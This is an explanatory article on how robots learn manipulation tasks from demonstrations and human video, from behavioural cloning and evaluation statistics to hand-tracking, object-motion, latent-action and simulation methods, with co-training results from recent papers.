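# Whether robots can learn tasks by watching, and what they generalise to from a single teacher

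## What does it mean for a robot to learn a task by observation?

In learning from demonstration, or imitation learning, a person teaches a robot a skill by performing it. A computer records the performance and a learning algorithm turns the recordings into behaviour, so an engineer doesn't have to write out the positions a robot arm must pass through. Learning from observation is the most demanding form, because the recording holds only what an onlooker would have seen.

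Suppose someone picks up a cup, sets it on a plate, and wants a robot arm in the same kitchen to do this from now on. The person is the *teacher*, though a teacher can also be a robot or a computer model whose behaviour another machine copies. One recorded performance of the task is a *demonstration*. The robot learns a *policy*, a rule that takes in readings from its cameras and joint sensors and outputs the next movement. Today the policy is nearly always a neural network. It runs repeatedly, perhaps ten times a second, until the cup is on the plate or the attempt fails. Teacher and robot each have an *embodiment*, meaning a particular body with its own joints, hands and sensors. These can differ considerably, since a person's hand has five fingers and many robot arms end in two flat jaws.

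For decades, researchers have worked on robots that learn by observation. ALVINN (1989) was a neural network that learned to drive a van from human driving, and by 1994 Kuniyoshi and colleagues were working on what they called learning by watching. The main change since then is scale. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the Toyota Research Institute's LBM Team (2025) trained policies on about 1,700 hours of robot demonstrations covering more than 500 tasks. Many of the newest systems are vision-language-action models, large networks that take images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Research on robots with multi-fingered hands has also shifted from simulation toward human demonstrations. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, Abuelsamen (2026) counted 13 papers from 2023 that used simulation for training and 4 that used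 human demonstrations. In 2025, demonstrations accounted for 22 of 34 papers.

### What each kind of lesson records

The teacher can grip the robot's arm and push it through the motion. Sensors in the joints record every angle along the way. A motor controller accepts joint angles as targets, so the recording can also be used as a list of commands.

The teacher can also control the robot from a distance, which roboticists call teleoperation. The demonstration then matches later use almost perfectly. On the TRI LBM Team's two-armed stations, the same controller turns small displacements of the gripper into joint movements, whether they come from the human operator during a demonstration or from the learned policy afterwards. The recording therefore contains, at each moment, the quantity that the policy will have to produce.

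A video of a person moving a cup shows fingers closing on the handle, the cup rising, and the cup coming down on a plate. It records no robot joint angles or gripper commands, because no robot was there. A perfect log of the teacher's muscle activity wouldn't supply these either, since the robot has no such muscles. *RIDM* (2019) writes an ordinary demonstration as a series of pairs $(s_t, a_t)$, where $s_t$ is the state at time $t$ and $a_t$ is the action the teacher took then. A demonstration for learning from observation contains only the states $s_t$.

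Handheld tools fall between these cases. A person carries a device that works like a robot's gripper, and the device's movements go into the dataset as actions even though no robot took part. The Toyota group collected 32 of its own 545 hours of data this way.

Video is attractive because there is so much of it. The TRI LBM Team describe collecting data on real robots as slow and expensive, and Burnwal and Mehta (2025), in *Learning from Observation*, say the field exists because the teacher's actions are difficult to obtain. Videos of people handling objects such as cups, however, are plentiful on the internet. Eze and Crick (2024), in *Learning by Watching*, review attempts to use such footage and treat the difference between a human hand and a robot gripper as one of the main obstacles.

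*Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) divides the problem into perception and control. For the cup, perception means working out from the pixels where the hand, cup and plate are, and control means finding motor commands that make a robot's cup travel the same way. *State-Only Imitation Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2020) shows that control remains a problem even when perception is solved. Its learner receives the teacher's states in exactly the form the robot uses, with no images to interpret, but the standard methods still can't be used because the actions between the states are missing.

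### Cloning the teacher's actions

When the actions are on record, the usual method is *behavioural cloning*. It treats the demonstrations as a pile of worked examples, each pairing an observation with the action the teacher took, and fits the policy to them as a statistician would fit any other predictor. Write $o_t$ for what the robot's sensors registered at moment $t$, $a_t$ for the teacher's action at that moment, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid o)$ for the probability that a policy with adjustable parameters $\theta$ assigns to action $a$ given observation $o$. Training searches for the parameters that achieve

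$$\max_\theta \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t),$$

where the sum runs over every recorded moment of every demonstration. Suppose that at one moment the teacher closed the gripper. A policy that gave this action a probability of 0.5 earns log 0.5, about −0.7, for that moment, and a policy that gave it 0.01 earns about −4.6. Raising the sum therefore means shifting probability towards whatever the teacher did. For continuous movements the probabilities become densities. If the policy's density is a bell curve of fixed width, maximising the sum amounts to minimising the squared distance between the policy's movement and the teacher's.

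A robot trained to minimise the squared distance between its actions and the teacher's will average demonstrations that differ. If half the demonstrations reach for the cup from the left of a milk jug and half from the right, the average movement goes into the jug. A diffusion policy starts from random numbers and removes noise step by step until a usable action remains, so it can produce a left or right movement without blending the two. It is still a copying method, because it is trained to predict the noise that the programmers mixed into the teacher's actions. The Toyota version outputs sixteen time steps of movement at once, executes eight, and then computes a new set from new camera images.

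The formula doesn't measure whether the cup ends up on the plate. In the squared-distance version, an error of two centimetres counts the same in mid-air, where it's harmless, as at the rim of the plate, where the cup tips over. The sum also covers only the situations the teacher got into, so a robot that drifts out of them has no examples to follow.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer the teacher's purpose. The algorithm looks for a reward, a numerical score, under which the teacher's behaviour would be the best available, then trains a policy by trial and error to collect that reward. The policy may use movements the teacher never made. In the method's common form, the score depends on both states and actions, which rules out video because video doesn't record actions. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (2018) instead scores pairs of successive states (cup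 above plate, then cup on plate), so it doesn't need the teacher's actions. The method's drawbacks are that the robot, or a simulation of it, must practise, and that many different rewards can explain the same behaviour.

### Movements, results and goals

Suppose a teacher puts a cup on a plate, reaching around a milk jug to do so, and the next day the jug is gone. A robot that copies movements still makes the detour, while one that reproduces results moves the cup straight to the plate. Now suppose the plate is replaced with a coaster. If the teacher only wanted to keep rings off the tablecloth, a robot that had adopted this goal would use the coaster, but one that reproduces results would be stuck without the plate.

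Psychologists call copying movements *imitation* and reproducing results *emulation*. David Wood coined the term "emulation" in 1988, and Michael Tomasello used it in 1990 to explain what apes learn from one another. Experimenters test for emulation with "ghost" demonstrations, in which fishing line moves the apparatus without anyone touching it. An animal that still learns the task must have learned it from how the objects moved.

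Roboticists tend to call all of these imitation. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* defines its aim as having the same effect on the environment as the teacher, without necessarily taking the same actions. This is emulation. The training method doesn't settle what a particular robot has learned, even with behavioural cloning, which looks like imitation in the strict sense. A policy cloned from lessons with the jug in a thousand different places may well head for the plate and ignore yesterday's path. The three robots could behave identically when everything is where the teacher had it, so telling them apart requires arranging the table differently.

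### When has the robot acquired the task?

Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, have worked out which differences to try. They define a task as a spread of starting situations, an instruction in words, and a function that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. Then they alter it, one thing at a time. An alteration is visual if it changes the camera images at the start, semantic if it changes the instruction, and behavioural if an expert would now have to move differently. One alteration can be several of these at once, which gives seven categories, and within them the taxonomy distinguishes 22 finer kinds. Their own running example is "put carrot on plate". With the cup instead, and the finer kinds gathered under six headings, it looks like this:

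| What changes | Example | What is different for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | The cup stands at the far end of the table | Images and movement |
| Objects | A red cup replaces a white one | Images |
| | A tall glass replaces the cup, under the same instruction | Images and movement |
| Scenes | A patterned tablecloth, or other objects nearby | Images |
| | A higher table | Images and movement |
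| Body | A different arm or gripper | Images and movement |
| Instruction | "Set the cup on the plate" replaces "put the cup on the plate" | Wording |
| Task | "Put the cup in the sink" | Wording and movement |

Some changes aren't visible in an image. A full cup can look just like an empty one from the side, but it's heavier and the robot shouldn't tilt it.

It is less certain whether the categories correspond to real abilities. Across the models that Gao and colleagues tested, scores on different visual changes rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.84, while the average correlation between scores on different semantic changes was −0.07. A robot that copes with a reworded instruction may still fail to identify "the orange one", so the claim that it "understands language" is too coarse.

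Nobody has set how many of these changes a robot must handle to count as having learned a task, and a single standard probably wouldn't suit every use. A packing-line robot may need to handle little more than new positions, while a household robot needs to handle nearly all the changes in the table.

### How to count successes

Researchers mostly report a success rate, the share of trials in which the robot did the task, but observers can disagree about whether a trial succeeded. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) describe a trial in which three of them watched a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink. The ice went in, but then the robot hesitated over the table, put the cup down and knocked it over. Two of the three scored the trial a failure and the third a success. The team recommends writing the success criterion in detail beforehand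 and having someone other than the person who wrote it score the trials.

Starting conditions can determine whether a policy succeeds. In the same work, a shirt-folding policy succeeded in 13 of 20 trials from four starting arrangements. After the lab was reorganised, the same policy failed all 8 trials from the same arrangements. A success rate also doesn't show how much of the task the robot completed. One pancake policy finished the whole job in only 4 of 23 trials but flipped the pancake in all 23.

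Then there is luck. Kress-Gazit and colleagues compared two policies at placing an energy bar on a tray, and one succeeded 13 times out of 20, the other 14. How much do 14 successes in 20 reveal about the rate the robot would show over thousands of trials? The Wilson interval, which Abuelsamen recommends, gives a range for that long-run rate:

$$\frac{1}{1+z^2/n}\left(\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}\right).$$

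Here $n$ is the number of trials, $\hat p$ the observed rate, and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. With $n = 20$ and $\hat p = 0.7$ this comes to $(0.796 \pm 0.223)/1.192$, or 48% to 85%. For 13 successes the range is 43% to 82%. The two ranges overlap almost entirely, and Kress-Gazit and colleagues declined to name a winner. But they did find that one policy's failures were mostly fumbled grasps, while the other policy picked up the bar all 20 times and then sometimes failed to put it on the tray.

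Even a perfect score leaves a policy's true success rate uncertain. After 20 successes in 20 trials, *Physical AI* (2026) puts the lower bound on that rate at 83.2%. Distinguishing a policy with a true success rate of 60% from one with 70% takes about 356 trials of each, at the usual standards of significance and power. By a rule of thumb in *RoboLab* (2026), success rates near one half are uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way after ten trials, and by about 10 after a hundred. These figures assume independent trials. They also describe one trained policy, and a second training run on the same demonstrations could produce a better or worse one.

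Few robotics papers come near such numbers. Of the 113 in Abuelsamen's survey, only 70 state a trial count, and among those that give a count for each task or condition on a real robot, the most common number is ten. The TRI LBM Team ran 50 real-world trials per task, policy and condition, in random order, with evaluators who didn't know which policy they were watching. The team still expects to have missed small effects, and warns that many papers in the field may be "measuring statistical noise". Fewer trials can be enough to detect a large difference. If one method succeeds in 2 of 20 trials and another in 16 of 20, the ranges are 3% to 30% and 58% to 92%, and chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap.

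## How can a video of a person be turned into movements of a robot?

Suppose a camera records a person picking up a cup and hanging it by the handle on a hook, and a robot arm with a two-jaw gripper has to learn the task from the video. The video contains no commands for the arm. The nearest substitute is the motion of the person's hand, but the robot has a different body. Roboticists use the term *correspondence problem* for working out what a learner should do, given what a teacher with a different body did.

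Human and robot bodies differ in shape and reach. Five fingers can wrap around a cup, but two jaws can only pinch it. A person can also lean or twist at the waist to get the cup onto a hook, which an arm fixed to a table can't do. *Imitating What Works* (Zhai, Zeng et al., 2026) trained policies for four makes of robot arm from the same human videos and ran them in simulation. Pouring from a can succeeded in 11 of 14 trials on one arm and 6 of 14 on another. The samples are small, but a difference is plausible because pouring needs large rotations, which push some arms to the limits of their joints.

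A motion that takes a person one second may also be too fast for the robot's motors or may shake the cup out of its grip. In the video, a human arm covers part of the scene, and that arm won't be there when the robot works. Zhai and colleagues avoid this by giving their policy only the first image, taken before the hand gets in the way. Finally, video doesn't record forces. Paliwal, Etukuru and colleagues (2026), in *Do as I Do*, point out that with a single camera it can be hard to tell whether a hand is touching an object or is just in front of it, let alone how hard it presses.

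### Copying the hand

The most direct solution is to treat the hand's motion as the action. *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo et al., 2026) does this by representing human and robot motion in the same format. It trains a policy on first-person videos, with the hand's position estimated in every frame, and on a smaller set of robot recordings. For the robot, the same quantities are calculated from the joint readings and the known geometry of the arm. The policy predicts where the wrists and fingertips should go next, and a separate program converts these targets into joint angles.

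Let $p_w(t)$ be the position of the wrist at time $t$ and $R_w(t)$ its orientation, written as a 3×3 rotation matrix, both in coordinates fixed to the room. Call the current moment 0, and let the rotation matrix $C$ be the orientation of the camera at that moment. The wrist's displacement and rotation are then

$$\Delta p_w(t) = C^{\top}\bigl(p_w(t) - p_w(0)\bigr),$$

$$\Delta R_w(t) = C^{\top}\,Q(t)\,C, \qquad \text{where } Q(t) = R_w(t)\,R_w(0)^{\top}.$$

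The bracket in the first formula is the distance the wrist has moved in each direction of the room. Multiplying by $C^{\top}$ converts it to the directions of the camera image. If the wrist moves to a hook that is 20 cm to its right and 30 cm above it in a level camera's view, the result is "20 cm right, 30 cm up", whether the person is facing north or south. This suits a policy that receives only the image and has no compass information.

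In the second formula, $Q(t)$ is the turn that takes the wrist from its current orientation to the later one, and the matrices on either side again convert it to the camera's directions. The formula gives the identity matrix if the wrist hasn't turned, and a quarter turn if the person makes a quarter turn to point the handle at the hook.

Fingertip positions are measured relative to the wrist at the same instant, $p_{f|w}(t) = R_w(t)^{\top}(p_f(t) - p_w(t))$, so closing the hand gives the same fingertip positions anywhere in the kitchen. Each pose (position and orientation) takes nine numbers, three for position and six for the first two columns of the rotation matrix, which determine the third. Each hand has one wrist pose and five fingertip poses, so two hands take 108 numbers per time step. The policy predicts 32 time steps at once.

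Sampling the video at constant intervals preserves the person's speed, while taking the same number of evenly spaced samples from every action, however long it took, removes it. Yuan and colleagues tried both methods. A vision-language-action model predicted wrist positions better with constant intervals, while a model that also predicts video did better with a fixed number of samples per action.

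Copying hand movements from video works less well for fine movements. Yuan and colleagues held the robot data fixed and increased the human footage from 1% to 100% of about 1,850 hours. The vision-language-action model's error in wrist displacement fell by 20% on recordings from a real two-handed robot that were kept out of training. Errors in wrist rotation and fingertip pose showed no consistent decline. The researchers suspect that hand-tracking errors obscure small movements, and that human and robot hands need different adjustments once they touch something. If this holds for the cup, more video would help the robot bring it near the hook but would do little to help it turn the cup so that the handle goes over the hook.

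There is no obvious way to map five fingertips onto the two jaws of a gripper. Zhai and colleagues note that some systems copy only selected parts of the hand, which severely limits the interactions they can handle. Even with a five-fingered robot, matching only the hand's geometry ignores the forces between hand and object. According to Paliwal and colleagues, this usually results in fingers that pass through the object in the computer model, fingertips that slide, and unstable grasps.

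The wrist formulas also don't account for the cup. If the robot grips it three centimetres lower than the person did and then copies the wrist's path exactly, the handle ends up three centimetres too high. A policy with a camera could correct for this, but only if it was trained to.

### Copying the motion of the object

The robot only needs to get the cup onto the hook, so it can take the cup's motion from the video and find its own way of producing it. Psychologists call this emulation. *Human2Any* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with a mug and a mug tree, a stand with several branches for hanging mugs.

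Their inputs are human videos from a camera that also measures depth, a set of grasps that each robot has tried out in simulation, and an outline of the task's stages, which a person supplies. Software finds the mug and the tree in the video and follows points on the mug in three dimensions. For every frame, an algorithm then looks for the one rotation $R_t$ and shift $d_t$ that best carry the points from their first positions $p_{0,m}$ to their current positions $p_{t,m}$:

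$$\min_{R_t,\,d_t}\; \sum_m \bigl\| R_t\,p_{0,m} + d_t - p_{t,m} \bigr\|^2 .$$

The method ignores points that the tracker has evidently lost and penalises sudden jumps between frames. Cheng and colleagues keep only the end of the motion, starting roughly 15 to 20 cm from the final position, and discard the movements of the arm and hand. They use these segments to train a diffusion model that takes the 3D shapes of a mug and a mug tree and generates ways for one to approach the other.

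A second diffusion model, trained on the simulated grasps, proposes ways for the particular robot to take hold of the mug. Once the gripper has closed, Cheng and colleagues assume that mug and gripper move as one rigid piece. If $T^{e}(0)$ is the gripper's pose at the grasp and $T^{\mathrm{rel}}(h)$ is the rotation and shift that the mug must have undergone by step $h$, the gripper's target is

$$T^{e}(h) = T^{\mathrm{rel}}(h)\,T^{e}(0).$$

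A good grasp and a good hanging motion can still be impossible to combine, for instance because the arm would have to pass through the tree. If one in 200 combinations works, blind sampling needs 200 attempts on average. *Human2Any* therefore scores many combinations while the diffusion models are still removing noise from them, duplicates the promising ones and drops the rest. In simulated layouts absent from training, this had a success rate of 71%, compared with 55% for checking only finished samples.

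On a real arm, *Human2Any* hung the mug in 7 of 10 trials, while a behavioural-cloning policy trained on 50 teleoperated demonstrations succeeded in 4 of 10. Ten trials are too few to distinguish those scores, but the totals over three tasks were clearly different, at 24 of 30 and 8 of 30. *Human2Any* also chooses the branch at run time, according to what the arm can reach without a collision, so it may hang the mug on a branch the teacher never used.

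| In the video of the cup | Copying the hand | Copying the object's motion |
|---|---|---|
| Path of the wrist | Kept | Discarded; a planner finds another |
| Placement of the fingers | Kept as fingertip poses | Discarded; a grasp model chooses |
| Cup's approach to the hook | Only as a consequence of the wrist's motion | Kept |
| Choice of hook | Follows the teacher's examples | Left open in *Human2Any* |
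| Strength of the grip | Not in the video | Not in the video |

A robot left to choose its own grasp can choose one that prevents it from finishing the task. A cup is easy to grip by the handle, for example, but a gripper holding it there gets in the way of the hook. Zhai and colleagues designed their method, Perceive-Simulate-Imitate, around the distinction between a stable grasp and one that allows the rest of the task.

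The first step, perceiving, turns each video into a series of poses of the moving object. In the simulation step, a virtual robot grasps the object in eight standard ways, from four sides and at two angles, and tries to carry out the recorded motion with each grasp. The object sticks to the gripper automatically, so this tests only whether the arm can complete the motion from that grasp. If all eight attempts fail, the video's trajectory is discarded. The imitation step trains a network to predict the object's motion and the chance that each of the eight grasps will work, given the first image, the outline of the object and a goal point. On the real robot, an ordinary grasp generator suggests stable grasps, each suggestion gets the score of the nearest standard grasp, and the robot uses the one with the highest score.

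After training on 1,580 clips of people moving objects and then on 35 videos per task, the robot completed pick-and-place in 16 of 20 trials. When Zhai and colleagues replaced the selected grasp with a random stable one, it completed 5, and its successes at drawing on a whiteboard fell from 12 to 1. For pick-and-place, filtering out bad trajectories removed just 6 of 50 recordings, but the policy trained without the filter succeeded 6 times instead of 16. The filter made almost no difference for pouring, with 12 successes without it and 13 with it.

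How a system describes the object's motion can matter as much. Zhai and colleagues compared their method, which predicts the object's poses, with one that predicts how individual points on the object will move and then calculates the pose from them. With the same grasp selection, their method stirred a pot in all 20 trials, while the point-based method did so in 1 of 20.

All of this depends on tracking the object, and in most of the bad recordings the object had blurred or a hand had covered it. A tracker that works without a 3D model of the object found too few points on a whiteboard marker, and the policy trained on its output never managed to draw. Both trackers that Zhai and colleagues tried also had trouble with nearly symmetric objects such as bottles, whose estimated rotation can drift because they look the same from every side. A cup also looks like that when the teacher's fingers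 hide its handle, and the robot needs to know which way the handle points.

A single rotation and shift can't describe how cloth deforms or how scissors open. Neither system checks for problems during the motion. Zhai and colleagues' policy plans everything from the first image, and *Human2Any* has no way to detect that the mug has slipped and replan.

### Filling in the missing actions

Another approach is to reconstruct the actions missing from the video, so that behavioural cloning becomes possible again. An *inverse dynamics model* takes two successive observations and estimates the action that led from the first to the second, $\hat a_t = g(o_t, o_{t+1})$. A robot can collect the model's training data by moving about and recording its own commands. The trained model can then add an estimated action to each step of a recording that has none.

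This works when the recording shows the same robot or a similar one. But when a human wrist turns between two frames, no robot motor command caused the change, and a model trained only on footage of grippers has little basis for estimating one.

*Latent actions* remove the need for a real command. An encoder network takes a frame $I_t$ and a later frame $I_{t+k}$ and summarises the difference in a few symbols from a fixed set. A second network receives only $I_t$ and the symbols, and predicts $I_{t+k}$. Training reduces the prediction error $\|\hat I_{t+k} - I_{t+k}\|^2$, along with a term that keeps the encoder's output close to the available symbols. The first frame already shows the cup, the table and the hook, so the symbols are useful only for describing what changed. For the cup, they might come to mean something like "up and towards the hook" without any labels.

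The symbols will describe any change that helps the prediction, including a shadow or a shift in the lighting. In *Action Intent as a Bridge*, Xia, Ma and colleagues (2026) try to separate the action from this noise in two passes. In the first, the predicting network also receives a text that gives the task and the rough motion, such as "move front, grasp". Because the text already accounts for the motion, the first set of symbols only has to describe the scenery. In the second pass, the team freezes that set, removes the text and adds a second set of symbols, which has to describe the motion.

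The rough descriptions use eight terms: six directions, "grasp" and "release". For robot recordings, a simple rule finds the direction in which the gripper moved furthest. For human videos, the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the descriptions and professional annotators corrected them, so the method needs more human labour than "learning from raw video" suggests.

A large vision-language model then learns from a mix of human and robot videos to predict the rough motion and the motion symbols, given an image and an instruction. These predictions can't control a robot directly, so the last stage uses demonstrations from the target robot to train a decoder that converts the symbols, the current image and the joint readings into commands.

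On LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, the finished system averaged 91.3% success. UniVLA, an earlier latent-action method that Xia and colleagues trained on the same data, averaged 88.1%, and LAPA, which Ye and colleagues published in 2024, scored 65.7%. When the team removed the text guidance and the step of predicting the rough motion, their system fell to 88.1%, so the cleaner symbols and the extra step together add about three points on this benchmark. The gap was wider on a real robot, at 82% against 70% over 12 tasks with 20 trials each.

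Latent actions reduce the need for robot demonstrations but do not eliminate it. Without the last stage, the system could predict the symbols for "up and towards the hook" but would have no command to send to the motors.

### Predicting what the video will show next

A *world-action model* uses the current image, an instruction and the state of the robot's body to predict the next few seconds of video and the actions that produce them. This approach is appealing because large video generators already exist, and they can produce a believable continuation of a scene in which a hand lifts a cup towards a hook. Human footage can improve the model's video predictions even when the actions are unknown, because the predicted frames can be compared with the real ones.

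Yuan and colleagues built their model on Wan2.1, a video generator with 14 billion parameters. A second network produces the actions, with access to the generator's internal representation of the video. During training, the two networks learn to recover the future video and actions from noisy versions. Only some models of this kind generate the future frames while the robot is working. A looser version of the idea, which Zhai and colleagues describe in earlier work, first generates a video of the task and then tracks the object in it, as one would in a real recording.

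In *EgoStudy*, the world-action model predicted robot actions more accurately than the vision-language-action model but gained less from additional human footage. In simulated kitchens, using all the footage instead of 1% of it reduced the world-action model's error in wrist displacement by 9.6%, compared with 14.6% for the vision-language-action model. When Yuan and colleagues replaced the video generator with a 5-billion-parameter one from a later series, the benefit from human footage shrank. They conclude that the approach relies on a powerful generator, but the two generators came from different series and may differ in more than size.

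Having to predict images may itself be an obstacle. Yuan and colleagues measured how differently each model represents human and robot images by dividing the distance between the two groups' averages by the spread within the groups. With more human footage, this ratio fell in the vision-language-action model but did not fall consistently in the world-action model. They hypothesise that a model that has to generate the next frame must represent whether the hand is skin or metal. A policy that only outputs a wrist movement does not need this information.

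A predicted video can also look right but be physically impossible. The jaws may pass through the handle, or the cup may stay up without resting on the hook. Either fault adds little to an error measured in pixels.

### Practising the motion in simulation

One approach is to have a robot in a physics simulator try to reproduce what the person does in the video. The simulator supplies the contacts and forces that the camera couldn't record. A badly held cup falls in the simulation, so faults in the grip show up.

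Paliwal and colleagues start from ordinary colour video, including clips from the internet. One program reconstructs the hand in 3D. Another builds a 3D model of the object from a single frame, then keeps its shape fixed while estimating its pose in every other frame. The two reconstructions can have different scales, so the team rescales the object to fit the hand.

The search for robot actions works by trial and error, without training a network. The computer makes many random variations $u_i$ of a sequence of commands, simulates each one, and computes a cost $J_i$ for how far hand and object strayed from the reference. In the standard form of this technique, the next sequence is a weighted average,

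$$u \leftarrow \sum_i w_i\,u_i, \qquad w_i \propto e^{-J_i/\lambda},$$

where a small $\lambda$ gives nearly all the weight to the best attempts. The computer repeats this with smaller and smaller variations.

Reconstructions from internet video are rough, and the basic search succeeded on only 25% of 655 of them. The biggest improvement, to 66%, came from adding a short warm-up in which the simulator holds the object in mid-air while the robot hand finds a grip. Adding random pushes, which rule out precarious grips, and a penalty for missing the moment of picking up or putting down raised the rate to 71%. But "success" here allows an average position error of up to 10 cm and a rotation error of up to about 29 degrees, which is too loose for a task like hanging a cup on a hook.

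Another difficulty with hanging a cup is that the method reconstructs only the hand and one object, so the simulation wouldn't include the hook. The output is also a fixed series of commands, not a policy, so it can't adapt if somebody moves the cup. Paliwal and colleagues replayed ten such series on a real pair of robot arms with five-fingered hands, after lining up the starting positions manually. They see the method mainly as a way to produce training data, and finished with 500 motions that people had checked.

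Usable internet footage turned out to be scarce. Paliwal and colleagues drew 2,000 ten-second clips from a collection that others had already filtered for hands handling objects. Only 187 showed a meaningful interaction, and 83 were good enough to reconstruct.

Reinforcement learning, which improves a policy through rewarded practice, can turn a reference motion into behaviour that adapts. *Learning Adaptable Dexterous Skills via Hybrid Dexterous Mimicking* (2026) describes a policy trained from a single human motion in two kinds of simulated environment at once. In one, the policy earns a reward at every step for staying close to the person's motion. In the other, the goal is shifted at random and the policy earns a reward only for reaching it, so it has to cope with situations that are not in the video.

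The video of the person can also be generated. In *Gen2Dex*, Qiu and Wang (2026) first build the scene in a simulator, then have a video generator add a human performing the task. They transfer the hand's motion to a robot hand and use reinforcement learning to train corrections to it. Starting from a simulated scene removes much of the guesswork because the simulator already has the exact shape and position of every object.

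The usefulness of simulated practice depends on the accuracy of the simulated physics, which Paliwal and colleagues name as an upper limit on how well their method can work on a real robot. The video doesn't show how heavy the cup is or how slippery its glaze is, so the simulation runs on assumed values for both, and the robot may drop the real cup using a grip that held in simulation.

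## Can a robot acquire a task just from watching people?

When researchers say that a robot learned a task from human video, they can mean that it learned to apply skills it already had to a new task, or that it learned the skills from video too. In the first case, people might have already steered a robot arm through thousands of household jobs before a video teaches it to put red cups on the left shelf and white ones on the right. The arm's policy has no robot data on sorting cups, but it has plenty on how to hold one. In the second case, the policy has no robot data at all, so the video must also teach it to pick up a cup. This is harder, and evidence that a robot can do the first doesn't establish that it can do the second.

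### Teaching an experienced robot something new

Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) tested the easier claim in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*. They started from π0.5, a vision-language-action model already trained on recordings of many different robots. For each of four tasks, they picked something that the robot recordings lacked and had people demonstrate it on video. They then fine-tuned two versions of the model, which means training them further on a smaller dataset. One version got robot recordings of the most similar task. The other got the same recordings mixed half and half with the human video, which is called co-training.

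| Task | In the robot recordings | Only in the human video | Score without and with the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling a spice rack | Spice racks in other homes | The kitchen used for the test | 32% → 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | Dressers in other homes | The bedroom used for the test | 25% → 50% |
| Clearing a table | Rubbish and dinnerware | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% → 63% |
| Packing eggs | Putting eggs into cartons | Sorting the eggs by colour | 57% → 78% |

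The spice rack and dresser scores are success rates. The table score is the share of nine objects that ended up in the right container, and the egg score is sorting accuracy.

The people in the videos wore a camera on the head and one on each wrist, to match the cameras on the robot's wrists. They recorded five hours of egg sorting and three hours of each of the other three tasks, 14 hours in total. Software tracked their hands and heads in three dimensions. A coordinate frame fixed to the palm, middle finger and ring finger represented the gripper, and the movement of the head represented the movement of the robot's base. The team didn't estimate from the video how open each hand was, so the model learned when to close its gripper from robot data only.

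The egg task most clearly separates learning a new rule from using an existing skill. The robot had to sort six white and six brown eggs from a bowl into two cartons. After training on robot recordings alone, it could put eggs in cartons but chose the carton more or less at random, which is why it scored 57%. Only the videos contained examples of sorting, so the improvement to 78% must have come from them.

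Kareer and colleagues ran 20 to 40 trials for each result, so the improvement on the dresser could be from 5 successes to 10 with 20 trials, or from 10 to 20 with 40. The first could be luck, which is a less likely explanation for the second.

The videos seem to have taught the model what to do next and also added to what it learned about movement from the robot recordings. In the spice and dresser tasks, the model first writes the next step in words and then produces a movement, so the team could add human video to either half separately. With video only in the half that writes the steps, the robot misapplied them. When told to pick up the spice bottle, it went for bottles already on the tray. With video only in the half that moves the robot, the written instructions stayed at "pick up spice bottle" long after the robot had done so. The robot did best when both halves were trained with human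 video. The egg and table tasks had no written step, so the videos can only have helped there through the predicted movements.

### How much robot experience does this take?

The same team repeated the experiment starting from six different models. The weakest was a vision-language model with no robot training. The next four had trained on 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the combinations of scene and task that the company Physical Intelligence had recorded on the robots used in the tests. The strongest had also trained on recordings from other kinds of robot.

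Human video did not help models that had 0% or 25% of the robot pretraining. It helped substantially at 75% and 100%, and most when the pretraining included other robots. On the dresser task, the video brought no improvement with up to 50% of the pretraining, and may have made the policy worse. On the egg task, more robot pretraining soon stopped improving the policy trained without human video, but it kept increasing the benefit from the video.

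Kareer and colleagues think that varied pretraining leads the model to represent human and robot scenes in the same way. They passed images of both through the fine-tuned models and plotted the internal representations in two dimensions. Without robot pretraining, the human and robot points formed separate clusters, which overlapped more as robot pretraining increased. Such plots can distort distances, and the overlap could accompany better transfer without causing it. A model pretrained on more scenes and tasks was also probably trained on more hours of robot data, so the amount of data could explain the result instead of its variety.

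For the egg and dresser tasks, Kareer and colleagues found human video about as useful as a similar amount of recordings of the robot doing the task itself. For clearing the table, they report 65% with robot recordings and 25% with "human data alone", but their main result for the same task is 63% with human video. The 25% may come from a model fine-tuned without robot recordings, but they don't explain the difference, so it's unclear how video compares with robot recordings on this task.

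They also collected 400 demonstrations of table clearing, about seven and a half hours' worth, on a different make of robot arm. These improved the policy too, but like the human video, they helped less than data from the target robot. For a model with this much pretraining, human video seems to be roughly as useful as demonstrations from an unfamiliar robot.

### Learning from people who aren't demonstrating anything

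The people in those 14 hours performed the robot's tasks repeatedly and took care to keep their hands in view. Most video of human activity isn't recorded this way. *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?* (Li, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) used 532 videos of people cooking, who moved as they normally would. The robot's six tasks included handling a book, stacking, pulling and pouring.

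In this experiment the robot did have data for each task. Li and colleagues recorded 50 teleoperated demonstrations in each of up to ten environments, where an environment is one object on one background. They tested the policies in four environments that weren't in the training data, with 15 attempts in each. The whole project took 3,480 trials on a real robot.

| Robot environments per task | Robot data only | With cooking videos added |
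|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.0% | 41.7% |
| 5 | 32.5% | 53.6% |
| 10 | 53.6% | 66.1% |

Training on data from five environments plus the videos gave the same average as training on data from ten environments without them. That would mean the videos replaced about 250 robot demonstrations per task, although the margins of error are around 13 percentage points either way. The benefit shrank as robot data increased, and at ten environments the margins with and without the videos overlap.

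The videos came from EgoExo4D, a public collection in which each activity is filmed by a camera on the person's head and four or five others around the room. Li and colleagues combined these views to locate the right hand accurately in three dimensions, which gave them 28 hours of usable data. Ordinary internet video has only one view, so they tested how much this matters by replacing their hand positions with those from HaWoR, a program that uses a single camera. Average success with three robot environments fell to 24.7%.

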